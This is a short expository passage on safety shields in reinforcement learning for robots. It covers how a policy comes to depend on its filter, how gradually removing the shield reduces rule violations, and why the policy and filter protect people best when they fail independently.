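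However, a policy that trains behind a filter may come to rely on it. When Carr and colleagues removed the shield abruptly after 1,000 episodes, the agent violated the safety rule in 1,867 episodes during the rest of training. When they instead gradually lowered the probability of applying the shield, the number dropped to 27. During the gradual removal, the agent was penalized for some of the actions the shield would have blocked, and learned to avoid them itself. Even if the filter stays on, a designer could give the policy a small penalty for every correction, so that it doesn't rely on the filter to avoid every hazard.

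A policy and a filter together protect people best if they fail in different situations. Suppose each misses 5% of the people in the robot's way. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.25% of those people. If both use the same camera and glare causes all the misses, the combined rate stays at 5%. A second network working from the same image, as in CARE, can correct recognition errors, but only a different sensor can help when the person isn't visible in that image.
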